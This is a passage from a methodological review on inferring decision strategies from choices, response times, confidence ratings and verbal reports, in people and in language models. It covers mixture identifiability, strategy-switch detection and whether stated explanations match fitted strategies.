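They also reanalysed data that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Eight people chose between two gambles at a time, and each person saw each of the ten pairs 20 times. The gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky had selected people who seemed prone to intransitive choices, such as preferring *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, but *c* to *a*. This can happen if someone chooses by the payoff when the chances look similar and by the chances when they clearly differ.

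An intransitive strategy with up to 20% errors fitted two of the eight people best. For the other six, the best fit was a mixture of always taking the better chance and always taking the larger payoff. But those two strategies pick opposite gambles in every pair, so mixing them is equivalent to using one of them with a constant error rate and no 20% limit. The result is good evidence that these six people's choices varied too much to fit the strategies with capped errors, but it doesn't show that anyone changed strategy.

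The result for the other two people is also hard to interpret. The paper defines the intransitive strategy as choosing the gamble with the better chance of winning, except for preferring the $4.00 gamble to the $5.00 one. But someone who chooses by the better chance of winning already has that preference.

### Finding a lasting switch

If a person draws a strategy anew from the same mixture on each trial, every order of the same choices is equally likely, but after a lasting switch, the choices that fit the old strategy should come first. If the 14 A choices on the diagnostic items all come before the six B choices, the person probably switched from TTB to WADD.

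*A simple and flexible Bayesian method for inferring step changes in cognition* (Lee, 2018) explains how to infer whether and when a change happened. Each potential change point starts with a probability of one half that it doesn't exist, and the other half is spread evenly over the trials at which it could occur (a spike-and-slab prior). The method then updates these probabilities using the choices.

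If a model allows at most one switch and gives it a 50% prior probability, 14 A choices followed by six B choices raise that probability to 99.8%, with a 79% probability that the switch came immediately after the fourteenth choice. If the six B choices instead come at every third choice, the probability of a switch falls only from 50% to about 37%. Twenty choices can therefore establish a clean switch, but they provide only weak evidence against one.

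The method also handles several changes. Lee suggests allowing about twice as many potential change points as the researcher expects. In a demonstration with three simulated series, the method correctly found no change in the first, one in the second and two in the third.

Lee, Gluck and Walsh (2019) applied this idea to strategies. Hough, Gluck and Lee (2020) describe the resulting models in *Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning*. The models combine people's choices with trial-by-trial data on how they process information, and they allow strategy switches anywhere in the experiment. Hough and colleagues report that the models generalized to an experiment in which people learned to sort faces into categories, but their abstract gives no figures.

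*Modeling Strategy Switches in Multi-attribute Decision Making* (Lee and Gluck, 2021) extends the method to estimate how prone each person and group is to switching, and which strategy tends to follow which. The paper applies the extended method to five earlier data sets, including one from 38 people who each made 120 choices, some while thinking aloud and some in silence. For these data, Lee's published code, *Switching Strategies*, includes TTB, WADD, EQW and guessing as possible strategies, and allows up to five switches per person.

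### Gradual change

A person can also move from one strategy to another gradually. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, models this as learning from success. Each strategy *i* has an expectancy *q*(*i*), and the probability of using it on trial *t* is its share of the total:

*p*ₜ(*i*) = *q*ₜ(*i*) / Σⱼ *q*ₜ(*j*)

After each choice, the model adds the payoff to the expectancy of the strategy the person used. The model also includes a constant rate of application errors.

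Rieskamp fitted this model to 24 people who each made 180 stock choices, paying 1 penny for every cue they looked at and earning 7 pence for every correct choice. At those prices, looking at all six cues could earn at most a penny, less than the average from choosing at random. Yet the average estimated probability of starting with TTB, which needs fewer cues, was .41, against .59 for WADD. The starting expectancies added up to the payoff from 18 correct choices. Someone with these average values who then used TTB 20 times, earning the full 7 pence each time, would use it next with a probability of about .72, so a single percentage for the whole session would be wrong for both the start and the end.

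*Strategy Switching in Sequential Decision Tasks* (Hu, Shen and Dai, 2023) found signs of switching in a different task, in which people repeatedly draw from four decks of cards and learn which decks pay. A model that allowed a change of strategy fitted about half of 617 people from ten studies better than three models that didn't. In a new experiment with 321 people, the switching model fitted a larger share of those who made 200 choices than of those who made 100. More choices may give people more opportunity to switch, but they also make a switch easier to detect, so the second result is weaker evidence that long tasks cause switching.

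### One weighted sum that looks like a mixture

In the 100-item example, the mixture fit much better than TTB with a constant error rate. A single weighted sum can fit just as well if its errors are more common when the options' scores are nearly tied.

Suppose the person always adds up the cues, with weights of 8, 4, 3 and 1. A then leads by 9 on Type 1 and 7 on Type 3, but by only 1 on Type 2. Let the probability of choosing A follow the same kind of S-shaped curve as before, where *d* is this lead:

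*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−.85*d*))

This gives 70% on Type 2 and more than 99% on the other two types. The log-likelihood is −12.3, almost the same as the mixture's −12.2, although this person never changes strategy.

The weights in this example were chosen to fit. If a researcher had to estimate them from the 100 choices, BIC would add 4.6 points for each extra parameter. But the mixture has an advantage too, because it assumes that the person never makes an application error. Estimating an error rate would also add 4.6 points to its BIC.

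More kinds of diagnostic item can help. Here are the predicted rates of choosing A on the four kinds in which the best cue alone favours A and at least two others favour B:

| Cues favouring B | 70:30 mixture of TTB and WADD | Noisy weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 2, 4 | 70% | 93% |
| 3, 4 | 70% | 97% |
| 2, 3, 4 | 70% | 50% |

If the observed rates look like the last column, the researcher can reject a mixture with fixed proportions, but not one whose proportions depend on the item. Someone might use WADD half the time when all three weaker cues oppose the share trend, but only 3% of the time when just the last two do. With suitable proportions for each item, such a person would produce exactly the rates in the last column, so repeating the items wouldn't help the researcher rule out this kind of mixture.

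*Adjusting the Spanner*, by Newell, Collins and Lee, tests a model that makes the distinction even less clear. The model treats TTB and weighing all the cues as versions of one process, in which a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to choose. A person with a low threshold stops at the first useful cue, while a high threshold keeps them searching. If a person's threshold varied from trial to trial, one researcher could call it a mixture of strategies and another a single strategy with a changing threshold. On either description, the statement "the share trend was enough for me" could be true on one trial and false on the next.

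### Explanations on individual trials

To separate a mixture with flexible proportions from noisy weighing, a researcher needs another measure that changes with the strategy on individual trials. The researcher could record which cues a person looks at, though people may not use everything they look at, as Hilbig and Moshagen (2014) note. The researcher could also use the stated strategy, if the person gives one on every trial.

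Suppose the person in the 100-item example mixes TTB and WADD and always reports the strategy honestly. About 30 of the 100 reports will describe adding up the cues, six on the diagnostic items where the person chose B and about 24 on the other 80 items. If the researcher fits only single strategies, TTB fits best, and all 30 reports contradict it. On the six B choices, the researcher records both an application error and a false explanation, although the person made no error and told the truth. The other 24 reports seem even less faithful, because the choices match TTB while the reports describe WADD.

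The researcher can instead compare the reports with the choices on the 20 diagnostic items. If the reports are accurate, they will describe adding up for all six B choices and stopping at the share trend for all 14 A choices. A random shuffle of the same 20 reports would have a 1 in 38,760 chance of matching all 20 choices.

A perfect match would rule out reports that are unrelated to the choices, but not rationalization, in which the person chooses by a noisy weighted sum and then gives whichever reason fits the choice. Reports collected before the choice are somewhat better evidence, though a person may already be leaning towards an option when they speak. The reports would also be better evidence if they predicted something else that depends on the strategy, such as how long the person took to choose.

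### When nobody can recover the proportions

Even if a researcher knows that someone is mixing strategies, the choices may not reveal which ones or how often. Suppose four strategies each follow a single cue and ignore the rest, and a study uses items X and Y:

| Cue followed | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share trend | A | A | A |
| Reserves | A | B | B |
| New projects | B | A | B |
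| Established company | B | B | A |

Items X and Y are enough to identify the strategy of anyone who uses one of these strategies consistently. Suppose instead that one person tosses a coin on each trial to decide between the share trend and the established-company cue, while another tosses a coin between reserves and new projects. Both choose A half the time on X and half the time on Y, so repeating the items can't tell them apart. If the second person says "I go by either the reserves or the new projects", a fit that attributes the choices to the other two cues is not evidence against that explanation.

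Adding item Z solves the problem because the first person always chooses A on it and the second always chooses B. More generally, if a person draws a strategy independently on each trial, choice rates on *n* item types can determine the proportions of at most *n* + 1 strategies.

Luo and colleagues make the same point about tests of language models. They built an artificial decider that sometimes updated its answers correctly and sometimes kept its old answer. Their full set of 36 observations distinguished this mixture from every pure policy but did not determine the exact proportions. As in the proof for pure policies, two mixtures that give identical responses can't be told apart by those responses. The limit therefore depends on what the test measures and doesn't imply that mixture proportions can never be recovered.

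Even when the proportions can be recovered in principle, the estimates may be imprecise. In the 100-item example, the 70% comes from only 20 choices and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

### Where language models' mixtures come from

A language model usually generates text by randomly drawing each word, or part of a word, according to a set of probabilities. Two runs on the same stock problem can therefore diverge early, and one may compare the share trends while the other totals the indicators. Practice can cause a lasting switch in strategy if the model answers all the problems in one conversation, but not if each problem has a fresh context, because then nothing carries over from one trial to the next.

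The prompt can also make a model's choices look randomly mixed. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) cites evidence that models favour particular list positions and labels. Suppose a model answers the 20 diagnostic items, ten with Stock A listed first and ten with Stock B first. It chooses TTB's option on all ten in one order and on four of ten in the other. The pooled figure is again 14 out of 20, but the choices are about 240 times as probable under a separate rate for each order as under a 70:30 mixture. Differences in wording can have the same effect, so researchers should compare the answers across versions of the prompt before pooling them.

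*Do Language Models Mix?* studies a related problem in matching pennies, a game in which good play requires choosing unpredictably. A model can fail because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it doesn't carry out the right ones. An explanation such as "I'll choose each side half the time" could therefore accurately describe a plan that the model fails to follow. Checking this takes many samples, since even with 120 replies per decision problem, the 95% margin of error around a rate of 50% is about nine percentage points.

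### When harder problems change the reasoning

Difficulty can also change the strategy. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a formal grammar (a set of rules for building strings of symbols) and asked whether the grammar could produce a given string. A valid method is to construct the string from the rules or show that this is impossible. The work required grows quickly with the length of the string.

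GPT-5 classified the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models. It labelled a response "rule-based" if the response tried to derive the string or prove that it couldn't be derived, and "heuristic" if the response relied on features that made the string seem likely or unlikely to be derivable. The share of rule-based responses peaked for short strings and fell quickly as the strings got longer. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, worked out a full derivation for a string of five symbols, but all three models increasingly used heuristics on longer ones.

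These labels describe stated strategies, because GPT-5 saw only the models' words. Petty and colleagues think the risk of unfaithful reasoning is low here, since nothing in the prompts pushes the models towards a particular answer. There is also some evidence that doesn't depend on what the reasoning says. The reasoning's length peaked at roughly 10% of the permitted maximum and then shrank as the strings got longer, although the valid method needs more steps for longer strings. The two smaller models also answered "yes" to nearly every string of 50 symbols, which is consistent with biased guessing.

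Correct answers alone would not have revealed the change. In one case, a model rejected a string because it lacked a certain symbol. The rejection was correct, but the symbol wasn't in the grammar.

The labels are also coarse. The judge agreed reasonably well with human annotators, but Petty and colleagues warn that some responses labelled rule-based may contain invalid steps. Those would be errors in applying a sound strategy rather than a change of strategy. For o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning was hidden, the researchers inferred the same shift only from the length of the reasoning. Shorter reasoning on longer strings is good evidence that these models weren't completing the full derivation, but it doesn't show what they did instead.

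If a researcher pooled all the lengths, the proportions of the resulting mixture would depend mainly on how many long strings the test contained. If one of these models described its general method as "I check whether the rules can produce the string", that would be fairly accurate for short strings and often wrong for long ones. Comparing the statement with the model's reasoning at each length would show where it stops being true.

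## Adding response times, confidence and other measures

Two strategies that predict the same choices may still predict different response times and levels of confidence. Glöckner's extension of the choice-based method, multiple-measure maximum likelihood, therefore fits choices, response times and confidence together.

### One likelihood for three measures

Each strategy now has to predict all three measures for every item type. Jekel, Nicklisch and Glöckner (2010), in *Implementation of the multiple-measure maximum likelihood strategy classification method in R*, predict TTB's decision times by counting mental steps. If the first cue separates the options, the person reads it for A, reads it for B, compares the two and chooses, which makes four steps. If the first two cues don't separate them but the third does, there are ten steps. WADD and EQW process every cue on every item, so their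 predicted times don't vary. TTB predicts that confidence rises with the validity of the cue that decided the choice, while WADD and EQW predict that it rises with the difference between the two options' totals.

Nobody knows how many milliseconds a step takes, so the method uses only the relative size of the predictions. It rescales them to add up to zero and span a range of one, which turns 4 and 10 steps into −.5 and +.5. The likelihood of one person's data is then:

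*L* = ∏ⱼ C(*n*ⱼ, *m*ⱼ) (1 − *e*)^*m*ⱼ *e*^(*n*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ) × ∏ᵢ N(*x*ᵢ; μ_T + *R*_T *t*ᵢ, σ_T) × ∏ᵢ N(*y*ᵢ; μ_C + *R*_C *c*ᵢ, σ_C)

The first product is the binomial formula from the choice-based method. In the other two, *x*ᵢ is the logarithm of the decision time on trial *i*, *y*ᵢ is the confidence rating, and *t*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ are the strategy's rescaled predictions. N(*x*; μ, σ) is the height at *x* of a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The scaling parameters *R*_T and *R*_C, which can't be negative, set how strongly the predicted differences show up in the data.

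A strategy that makes varying predictions for both times and confidence has seven free parameters. WADD and EQW have six, because they don't need *R*_T, and BIC penalizes the extra parameter.

Multiplying the three parts assumes that the measures are independent once the strategy's predictions are accounted for. Glöckner points out that a strategy can predict that slow items get low confidence, and the formula allows for this. But if a person is both slower and less confident on some trials of the same item type, the formula partly counts the same evidence twice.

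### The parallel constraint satisfaction model

The extension matters most for parallel constraint satisfaction (PCS), the network model mentioned earlier. PCS predicts much the same choices as WADD, but through a partly automatic process that involves no deliberate adding.

In the version that Forst and Glöckner use, a driver node feeds each cue through a link whose strength is the cue weight given earlier, (validity − .50)^*P*. Each cue has a link to each option, of +.01 for a favourable value and −.01 for an unfavourable one, and the two options inhibit each other through a link of −.20. A node's input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the strength of the link. All nodes update at once:

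*a*(*t* + 1) = .9 *a*(*t*) + input × (1 − *a*(*t*)) if the input is positive

*a*(*t* + 1) = .9 *a*(*t*) + input × (*a*(*t*) + 1) if the input is negative

The updating stops once the network barely changes. The model then chooses the option with the higher activation. The number of updates predicts the decision time, and the gap between the two options' activations predicts confidence.

Activation also flows back from the options to the cues, so evidence for the leading option gains strength during the decision. Forst and Glöckner cite findings that people re-evaluate evidence this way while deciding. Someone who later reports how much each cue mattered may therefore honestly give different weights from those they started with.

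### Same choices, different times

TTB, WADD and PCS all choose A on the two items below, which use the four stock cues with validities .90, .80, .70 and .60. Cues not listed are the same for both stocks.

| Item | Cues favouring A | Cues favouring B | TTB's time | WADD's time | PCS's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | share trend | reserves | shorter | same | longer |
| One-sided | new projects, established company | none | longer | same | shorter |

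TTB predicts a faster response on the conflict item, where it stops at the first cue, than on the one-sided item, where it needs three. PCS predicts the opposite. With *P* at 1.9, and before any feedback from the options, the four cues settle at activations of about .64, .50, .32 and .11. A's net support is therefore .14 on the conflict item and .43 on the one-sided item, and the options take longer to separate when net support is smaller.

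Suppose someone sees each item ten times and typically takes 4.4 seconds on the conflict item and 3.0 on the one-sided item. The average log times (in milliseconds) are 8.4 and 8.0, with a standard deviation of .4 within each item. All three strategies match the same choices, so the choices can't distinguish them. PCS fits the time difference with *R*_T = .4. WADD treats all 20 times as one distribution, which makes the data 9.3 times less probable than under PCS. TTB predicts the opposite difference, so its best *R*_T is zero and it fits no better than WADD.

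After the penalty for the extra parameter, PCS leads WADD by 3.1 BIC points if *N* is the number of item types times the number of measures, as Jekel, Nicklisch and Glöckner recommend. If *N* is instead the total number of observations (40), the lead shrinks to 0.8 points.

With only twenty trials, the method often misclassifies people. With the recommended *N*, it correctly classifies a true PCS user whose log times differ by one standard deviation between the items about 86% of the time. If the difference is half a standard deviation, the figure is about 50%. The method misclassifies a WADD user whose times don't differ at all as a PCS or TTB user about 27% of the time. Using 40 as *N* cuts this error rate to about 7%, but it also reduces correct classifications of PCS users with the larger difference from about 86% to 63%.

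Glöckner found a similar dependence in simulations with 60 choices per decider. The method recovered TTB and EQW almost perfectly. It recovered PCS acceptably when the slowest and fastest item types differed by at least one standard deviation, but it mistook many PCS users for WADD users when the difference was smaller. With 120 choices, it also recovered PCS acceptably at a difference of .75 standard deviations, but not at .5. The simulated deciders' response times all matched their strategies' predictions, apart from random noise.

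### What the extra measures changed

Glöckner and Bröder (2011), in *Processing of recognition information and additional cues*, had 83 students judge which city was larger in 120 pairs of American cities. The screen showed whether each city was a state capital, had a bishop and had a major university. Whether the student recognised the city served as a fourth cue. The strategy set contained TTB, a version of TTB that always checks recognition first, and two versions of PCS.

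PCS best explained the data of 63.75% of the students when only choices were used, and a noncompensatory strategy best explained 32.5%. The shares were 77.5% and 22.5% when all three measures were used. The change was not statistically significant (*p* = .12), but the test treated the two sets of labels as if they came from different people. A test of how many students changed label would have been more suitable.

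Among the 12 students whom the full method classified as TTB users, only a quarter had response times that were significantly related to TTB's predictions, and half had confidence ratings that were. For the 38 users of the simpler PCS version, the figures were 61% and 82%. The TTB labels therefore rested mainly on choices. Either these students weren't following TTB's steps, or the theory of how long those steps take is wrong.

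After the task, the students rated how much they had relied on each cue, and these ratings were used as the PCS weights. TTB's search order came from their ranking of the cues. This is a sensible way to allow for individual differences, but comparing the resulting labels with the students' explanations of their decisions would be partly circular.

Forst and Glöckner used the method to test whether deliberate decisions involve a different process from intuitive ones. They told about half of their participants to decide intuitively and quickly, and the others to reflect and take their time. Those told to reflect averaged 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for those told to decide intuitively. The mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall, PCS fit 59% of participants best, WADD 28%, and TTB or EQW 13%.

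The individual classifications behind those shares are quite uncertain. Forst and Glöckner repeated the classification with cross-validation, which fits a model to some trials and scores it on the rest. PCS's share rose to 70%, and 38 of the 128 people were assigned a different strategy, even counting the two versions of PCS as one. Only 12 of the 36 people first classified as WADD users kept that label, and 22 were reclassified as PCS users. If one of those 22 had said "I weighed up all the experts", the scoring method could have determined whether that statement matched the fitted strategy.

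The extra measures are also noisy. Within individuals, PCS's predicted response times correlated with the actual times at only .25 on average, so they explained roughly 6% of the variation from trial to trial. TTB's predictions did worse, with a correlation of −.04. For confidence, WADD's predictions correlated slightly better than those of the fitted PCS model (.35 against .33).

Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, combined choices and response times in a Bayesian model. People chose the more valuable of two diamonds, described by four or eight attributes. The model let TTB users take longer when they had to check more attributes to find one that separated the diamonds, and gave WADD and EQW users one average time for all items. In the first experiment, with 80 people, 12.5% of those who saw four attributes were classified as TTB users, compared with 45% of those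 who saw eight. In the second, with 160 people and more training, the shares were 1.25% and 10%.

A check that used only choices gave very similar results, so response times added little to the labels. They were more useful for judging whether people add up evidence automatically, which could not be determined from the labels. In the second experiment, the median WADD user took 4.5 seconds with four attributes and 13.3 seconds with eight. Time nearly tripled while the information doubled, which suggests that people added up the evidence slowly and deliberately with eight attributes. PCS might describe the four-attribute choices well and still be the wrong account of the eight-attribute choices.

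### When the theory of times is wrong

Every added measure needs a theory that links it to the strategy, and that theory can be wrong even if the strategy is right. Suppose someone deliberately adds up the weighted cues and rechecks the sum when the totals are close. They will be slower on the conflict item, where A leads by only .10 with chance-corrected weights, than on the one-sided item, where it leads by .30. Because the method assumes that WADD takes the same time on every item, adding response times will lead it to classify them as a PCS user and make their true explanation, "I added up the indicators", look false.

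Forst and Glöckner found that people decided faster when the evidence agreed, although the number of cues was constant. They treat this as incompatible with conscious step-by-step adding. The result is good evidence against adding that always takes the same time, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that people add and then double-check.

Pachur tested versions of WADD and EQW in which people respond faster when the evidence is clearer, and found that the fixed-time versions did better. But Pachur had grouped the items by where TTB would stop, so the groups may have differed too little in evidence strength for this to be a strong test.

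In the method's defence, analysing choices alone also requires a theory of errors, and it can't separate WADD from PCS at all. Adding measures makes it harder for a wrong strategy to fit best, because it must predict all three. The assumptions can also be tested. A researcher can check whether *R*_T and *R*_C differ from zero, try several timing rules for each strategy, and repeat the analysis without each measure in turn. If someone is classified as a PCS user under one plausible timing rule and a WADD user under another, the label shouldn't count against what they say.

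### Second measures for language models

A language model's response time depends mostly on how much text it generates and on the hardware, so it is a poor equivalent of a person's decision time. Several other measures could replace it. The table shows what TTB and WADD would predict for each on the same two items, assuming that TTB has a constant error rate and that WADD makes more errors when the totals are close.

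| Measure | TTB | WADD |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | same on both items | lower on the conflict item |
| Agreement across repeated samples | same on both items | lower on the conflict item |
| Stated confidence | higher on the conflict item | lower on the conflict item |
| Length of reasoning | shorter on the conflict item | same on both items |
| Cues requested | one on the conflict item, three on the other | all four on both items |

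**Answer probability** is the probability that the model gives to "A" just before it answers. It resembles a person's confidence, but can be measured without asking for it. With the error curve used earlier for noisy WADD, it would be 60% on the conflict item and 77% on the one-sided item. If the model reasons in writing first, however, it may already have chosen A in the text, and the probability will then be near 100% even if the decision was close. The probability also reflects any preference for a label or a position. For example, if the model gives a stock 95% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, averaging the log odds gives about 84%. This removes the preference if it adds the same amount to the log odds of whichever stock comes first.

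**Agreement across repeated samples** solves the first of these problems, because the model can reason afresh each time. Using a fresh context for each sample also avoids the memory and fatigue that affect people's repeated choices. But agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a temperature of zero, a model may give the same answer nearly every time, even when the options are almost equally good. Agreement is also calculated from the choices themselves, so a researcher who has already included every sample in the choice part of the likelihood can't count it again as a separate measure.

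**Stated confidence** separates the strategies best on these items, because TTB and WADD predict opposite differences in confidence between the two items. TTB predicts 90% confidence on the conflict item and 70% on the other. But if the prompt gives share trend's accuracy as 90%, a model or a person could repeat that figure and look like a TTB user. A rating scale without percentages would make copying less likely. Stated confidence is also a self-report, so it is weak independent evidence when the researcher doubts the model's self-reports.

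**Length of reasoning** can substitute for decision time because each written step adds text, but a model may also write at length even when the item doesn't require it, or repeat a calculation it has already finished. In the grammar study described earlier, models wrote less as the strings got longer, although the valid method needed more steps. A short text can therefore mean that the item was easy or that the model didn't carry out the full method.

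**Cues requested** can be recorded if the researcher hides the cue values and lets the model request them. Hiding cues changes the task for people. Glöckner notes that it forces them to look things up one at a time and interferes with quick comparisons. A model may have the same difficulty. If requests are free, the model also has little reason to stop early, so the researcher could charge for each cue, as Rieskamp did with people.

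The stated strategy could in principle be one more measure, but not in a fit that is meant to test it.

### Sampling, inference and the length of reasoning

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, recorded which evidence models gathered as well as their conclusions. In each game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then guesses which button favours red. The best possible strategy identifies it in 67.8% of games.

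Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall from that figure into sampling loss, which comes from pressing uninformative buttons, and inference loss, which comes from drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. The 46 people lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Eight language models with extended reasoning lost more through sampling (5.1 points on average) than through inference (2.9). A model's choice of evidence can therefore be a poor guide to how well it uses evidence. These models usually named the most probable button at the end, but during the game they pressed it less consistently than people did, even though pressing it was the best policy.

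Extended reasoning reduced the eight models' inference loss by 10.9 points on average, but their sampling loss by only 3.0. Yet one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per sampling round and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer. Guiomar and colleagues conclude that the amount of reasoning doesn't explain where reasoning helps.

The contrast is smaller within gpt-oss-20b. Its sampling loss fell by about 6 points and its inference loss by about 7, so both kinds of decision benefited similarly, although one used far more text. Length is therefore still a poor measure of benefit, as it can be for people, who may spend longest on the problems where extra thought helps least. But this doesn't show that length is a poor measure of the number of steps, which is what a strategy predicts.

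The study also includes gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about one 15-round game. With high reasoning effort, the model counts the results, finds that A was red on three of four presses and C on five of seven, and picks A because it has the highest share of red. Bayes' rule also favours A, with a probability of 44% against 29% for C. But the two methods can give different answers. If one button was red on its only press and another on nine of ten, the first has the higher share of red, but Bayes' rule makes the second 22 times as probable. Games like that would test whether the model follows the rule it describes.

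With low effort, the model writes that C came up twice, both times red, and picks C. This is wrong as a summary of the game, because the model had pressed C seven times and seen green twice. But its first two presses were both of C and both showed red, and a fit to its low-effort choices suggests that it overweights early evidence. The sentence may therefore be a fairly accurate account of what drove the choice, even though it misdescribes the game, but this is a single example.

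The fitted model behind that result tracks the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the buttons. One parameter, β, describes memory. Zero means perfect memory, a positive value favours recent evidence and a negative value favours early evidence. A second parameter describes how sharply the final choice follows the remembered evidence. Extended reasoning usually moved β towards zero and made the final choices sharper.

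Guiomar and colleagues then compared the fitted variables with gpt-oss-20b's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each button, they averaged the activations recorded just before the model chose it, and checked which average the activations were closest to in each round of an example game. The evidence in that game switched from favoring C to favoring A around round 11. With high effort, the activations moved away from C in round 12 and settled near A from round 14. With low effort, they stayed near C throughout, as the fitted memory did.

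This is suggestive, but Guiomar and colleagues describe the link as correlational and show it for only one game. The activations come from the last five tokens of reasoning before each choice, so they may just reflect the choice the model is about to make. The fitted variables predict those same choices, so the two could match even if the model computes nothing like the fitted memory. Rounds in which the favoured button is unavailable would provide a stronger test, because the model then has to press something else. If the activations still indicated the unavailable button, they would reflect the model's estimate of which button is better, and not just its upcoming choice.

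## What people say and what their choices fit

Studies that compare people's explanations with their choices have reached conclusions ranging from almost no self-knowledge to a great deal of it, partly because researchers fitted the choices in different ways and asked people different questions.

Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against self-knowledge in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, describe Nisbett and Wilson as holding that people are largely unaware of the mental operations behind most of their choices, and that their explanations are mostly inferences after the fact. On this view, someone who says "I chose that home because I like space" may be applying a general theory of what people like, without remembering anything about the decision.

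In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon treated reports more like instrument readings. They argued that recording what people say requires a theory of how they produce it, just as weighing an object requires a rudimentary theory of the balance. That theory includes which memory holds the information and whether talking interferes with the task. On this view, a remark made during a decision and an answer given an hour later are different measurements, and one can be accurate when the other isn't.

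### Predicting the weather from cards

Gluck, Shohamy and Myers (2002), in *How do People Solve the "Weather Prediction" Task?*, fitted strategies to people's choices in a task they learn from feedback. On each trial, a person sees one to three cards from a set of four (14 possible patterns) and predicts rain or sun. Two cards point to the right weather 80% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. The candidate strategies included combining all the cards (the best strategy), relying on one card, and a "singleton" strategy, in which people know what each card means by itself but guess when they see more than one.

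According to *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* (2014), a later study of children, Gluck and colleagues found no correlation between the strategies people used and the ones they reported. Most people couldn't report a strategy, and those who did were unlikely to name the one that fitted their choices.

But the fitted strategies were themselves doubtful. The scoring formula, as the 2014 study gives it, compares how often a strategy predicts "sun" for each pattern with how often the person chose it:

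score = Σ (expected − actual)² / Σ (presentations)²

Both sums run over the patterns, and a score below .1 counts as a fit. Suppose someone guesses throughout, and each pattern appears 14 times, for a total of 196 trials (the original had 200). The person chooses "sun" about seven times per pattern. The singleton strategy predicts either 14 or 0 "sun" choices for each of the four single-card patterns, which is off by about seven, but it predicts seven for each of the other ten, which is close to the person's actual count. Guessers would score .09 on average, and about 70% of them would be classified as singleton users. If one of them truthfully said "I was just guessing", that answer would count as a failure of self-knowledge in the comparison.

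The risk is smaller in short blocks. Over 50 trials, a guesser would average about .14. But the labels may have varied too little for even accurate self-reports to correlate much with them. *Generalized lessons about sequence learning* reports that about 80–90% of Gluck and colleagues' participants used the singleton strategy early in the task.

Meeter, Myers and colleagues (2006), in *Strategies in probabilistic categorization*, revised the method by fitting a longer list of strategies to short runs of trials, so that they could detect switches between strategies, and by allowing for people who followed no recognisable strategy. Meeter, Radics and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic categorization*, compared this analysis with a regression that estimates a weight for each card and lets the weights drift over time. They used each method to predict 30 students' next choices from their previous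 30 trials.

The strategy analysis, which assumes that people follow rules, and the regression, which assumes that they gradually adjust weights, did about equally well. The regression was wrong on roughly 30% of trials. The strategy analysis made fewer wrong predictions, but it made no prediction on 46% of trials, and counting half of those as errors removed its advantage. Both methods tended to predict the same students well or poorly, with a correlation of .95. They made opposite predictions on only about 3% of trials, and on those the students more often chose what the strategy analysis predicted. This slightly favours rules, as do the sudden jumps in some students' fitted weights. The evidence is close enough that a student who said "I followed a rule" and one who said "I got a feel for the cards" could each have found a fit consistent with what they said.

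In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), Lagnado and colleagues asked people how well each card predicted the weather and how much they relied on it, instead of asking them to name a strategy. They reported that people had accurate knowledge of both the task and their own judgments. They also fitted people's choices differently, using regressions, which suggested that people can appear to use a poor strategy when they are only learning the cards gradually. For example, someone who has learned the two strong cards but not yet the weak ones might look like they are following a simple rule.

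The 2014 study asked children the easier question of whether each prediction came from guessing, intuition, a sense of knowing, memory or a rule. Their accuracy was no better than chance when they reported guessing or intuition, but it was above chance by the last block when they reported memory or a rule. This is some evidence that the children could tell whether they knew an answer, but it doesn't show that they knew how they had worked it out. Only 15 of the 28 children who did the real task had enough data for the analysis.

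### Thinking aloud over 120 stock choices

Walsh and colleagues' study avoids two of these problems. The 19 participants spoke while they decided, and the program recorded every cue value they uncovered. A correct choice earned 10 cents, and each value cost one cent to see.

TTB best fitted the choices of 12 people, tallying (EQW) those of four and WADD those of two. One person's choices fitted TTB and a compensatory strategy equally well. The recorded searches supported these labels. People in the TTB group uncovered the most valid cue first on 92% of trials, compared with 41% for the WADD and EQW users, and stopped as soon as a cue separated the stocks on 85%, compared with 51%. A larger share of the TTB users' remarks was also about a single indicator. At the group level, then, what people said was consistent with their searches and choices.

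Checking individual explanations was much harder. The participants made 2,280 choices in total, but TTB and WADD predicted different choices on only 20 of each person's 120 trials, and people made an informative remark on only about a third of trials. That left 92 trials, or 4% of the total, on which a remark could contradict the choice. The counts by type of remark add up to 93, with the remark matching the choice on 72 trials and contradicting it on 21. Remarks that gave a reason for the decision matched 85% of the time, compared with 71% for remarks about the cues during the search.

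Walsh and colleagues then examined the 21 contradictions:

| What had happened | Trials |
|---|---|
| The person counted yeses, but only on some of the cues | 8 |
| The person searched as TTB prescribes, then decided by the majority of cues | 6 |
| The person gave up the search and guessed | 2 |
| Unexplained | 5 |

Suppose the share trend favours Stock A, while reserves and new projects favour Stock B. Someone who uncovers only the share trend and the established-company cue sees one yes for A and none for B. They say "one yes against none" and choose A. TTB also picks A, while counting all four cues would give B, so the trial looks like a TTB choice with a false explanation, even though the person did count the cues they uncovered, as they said.

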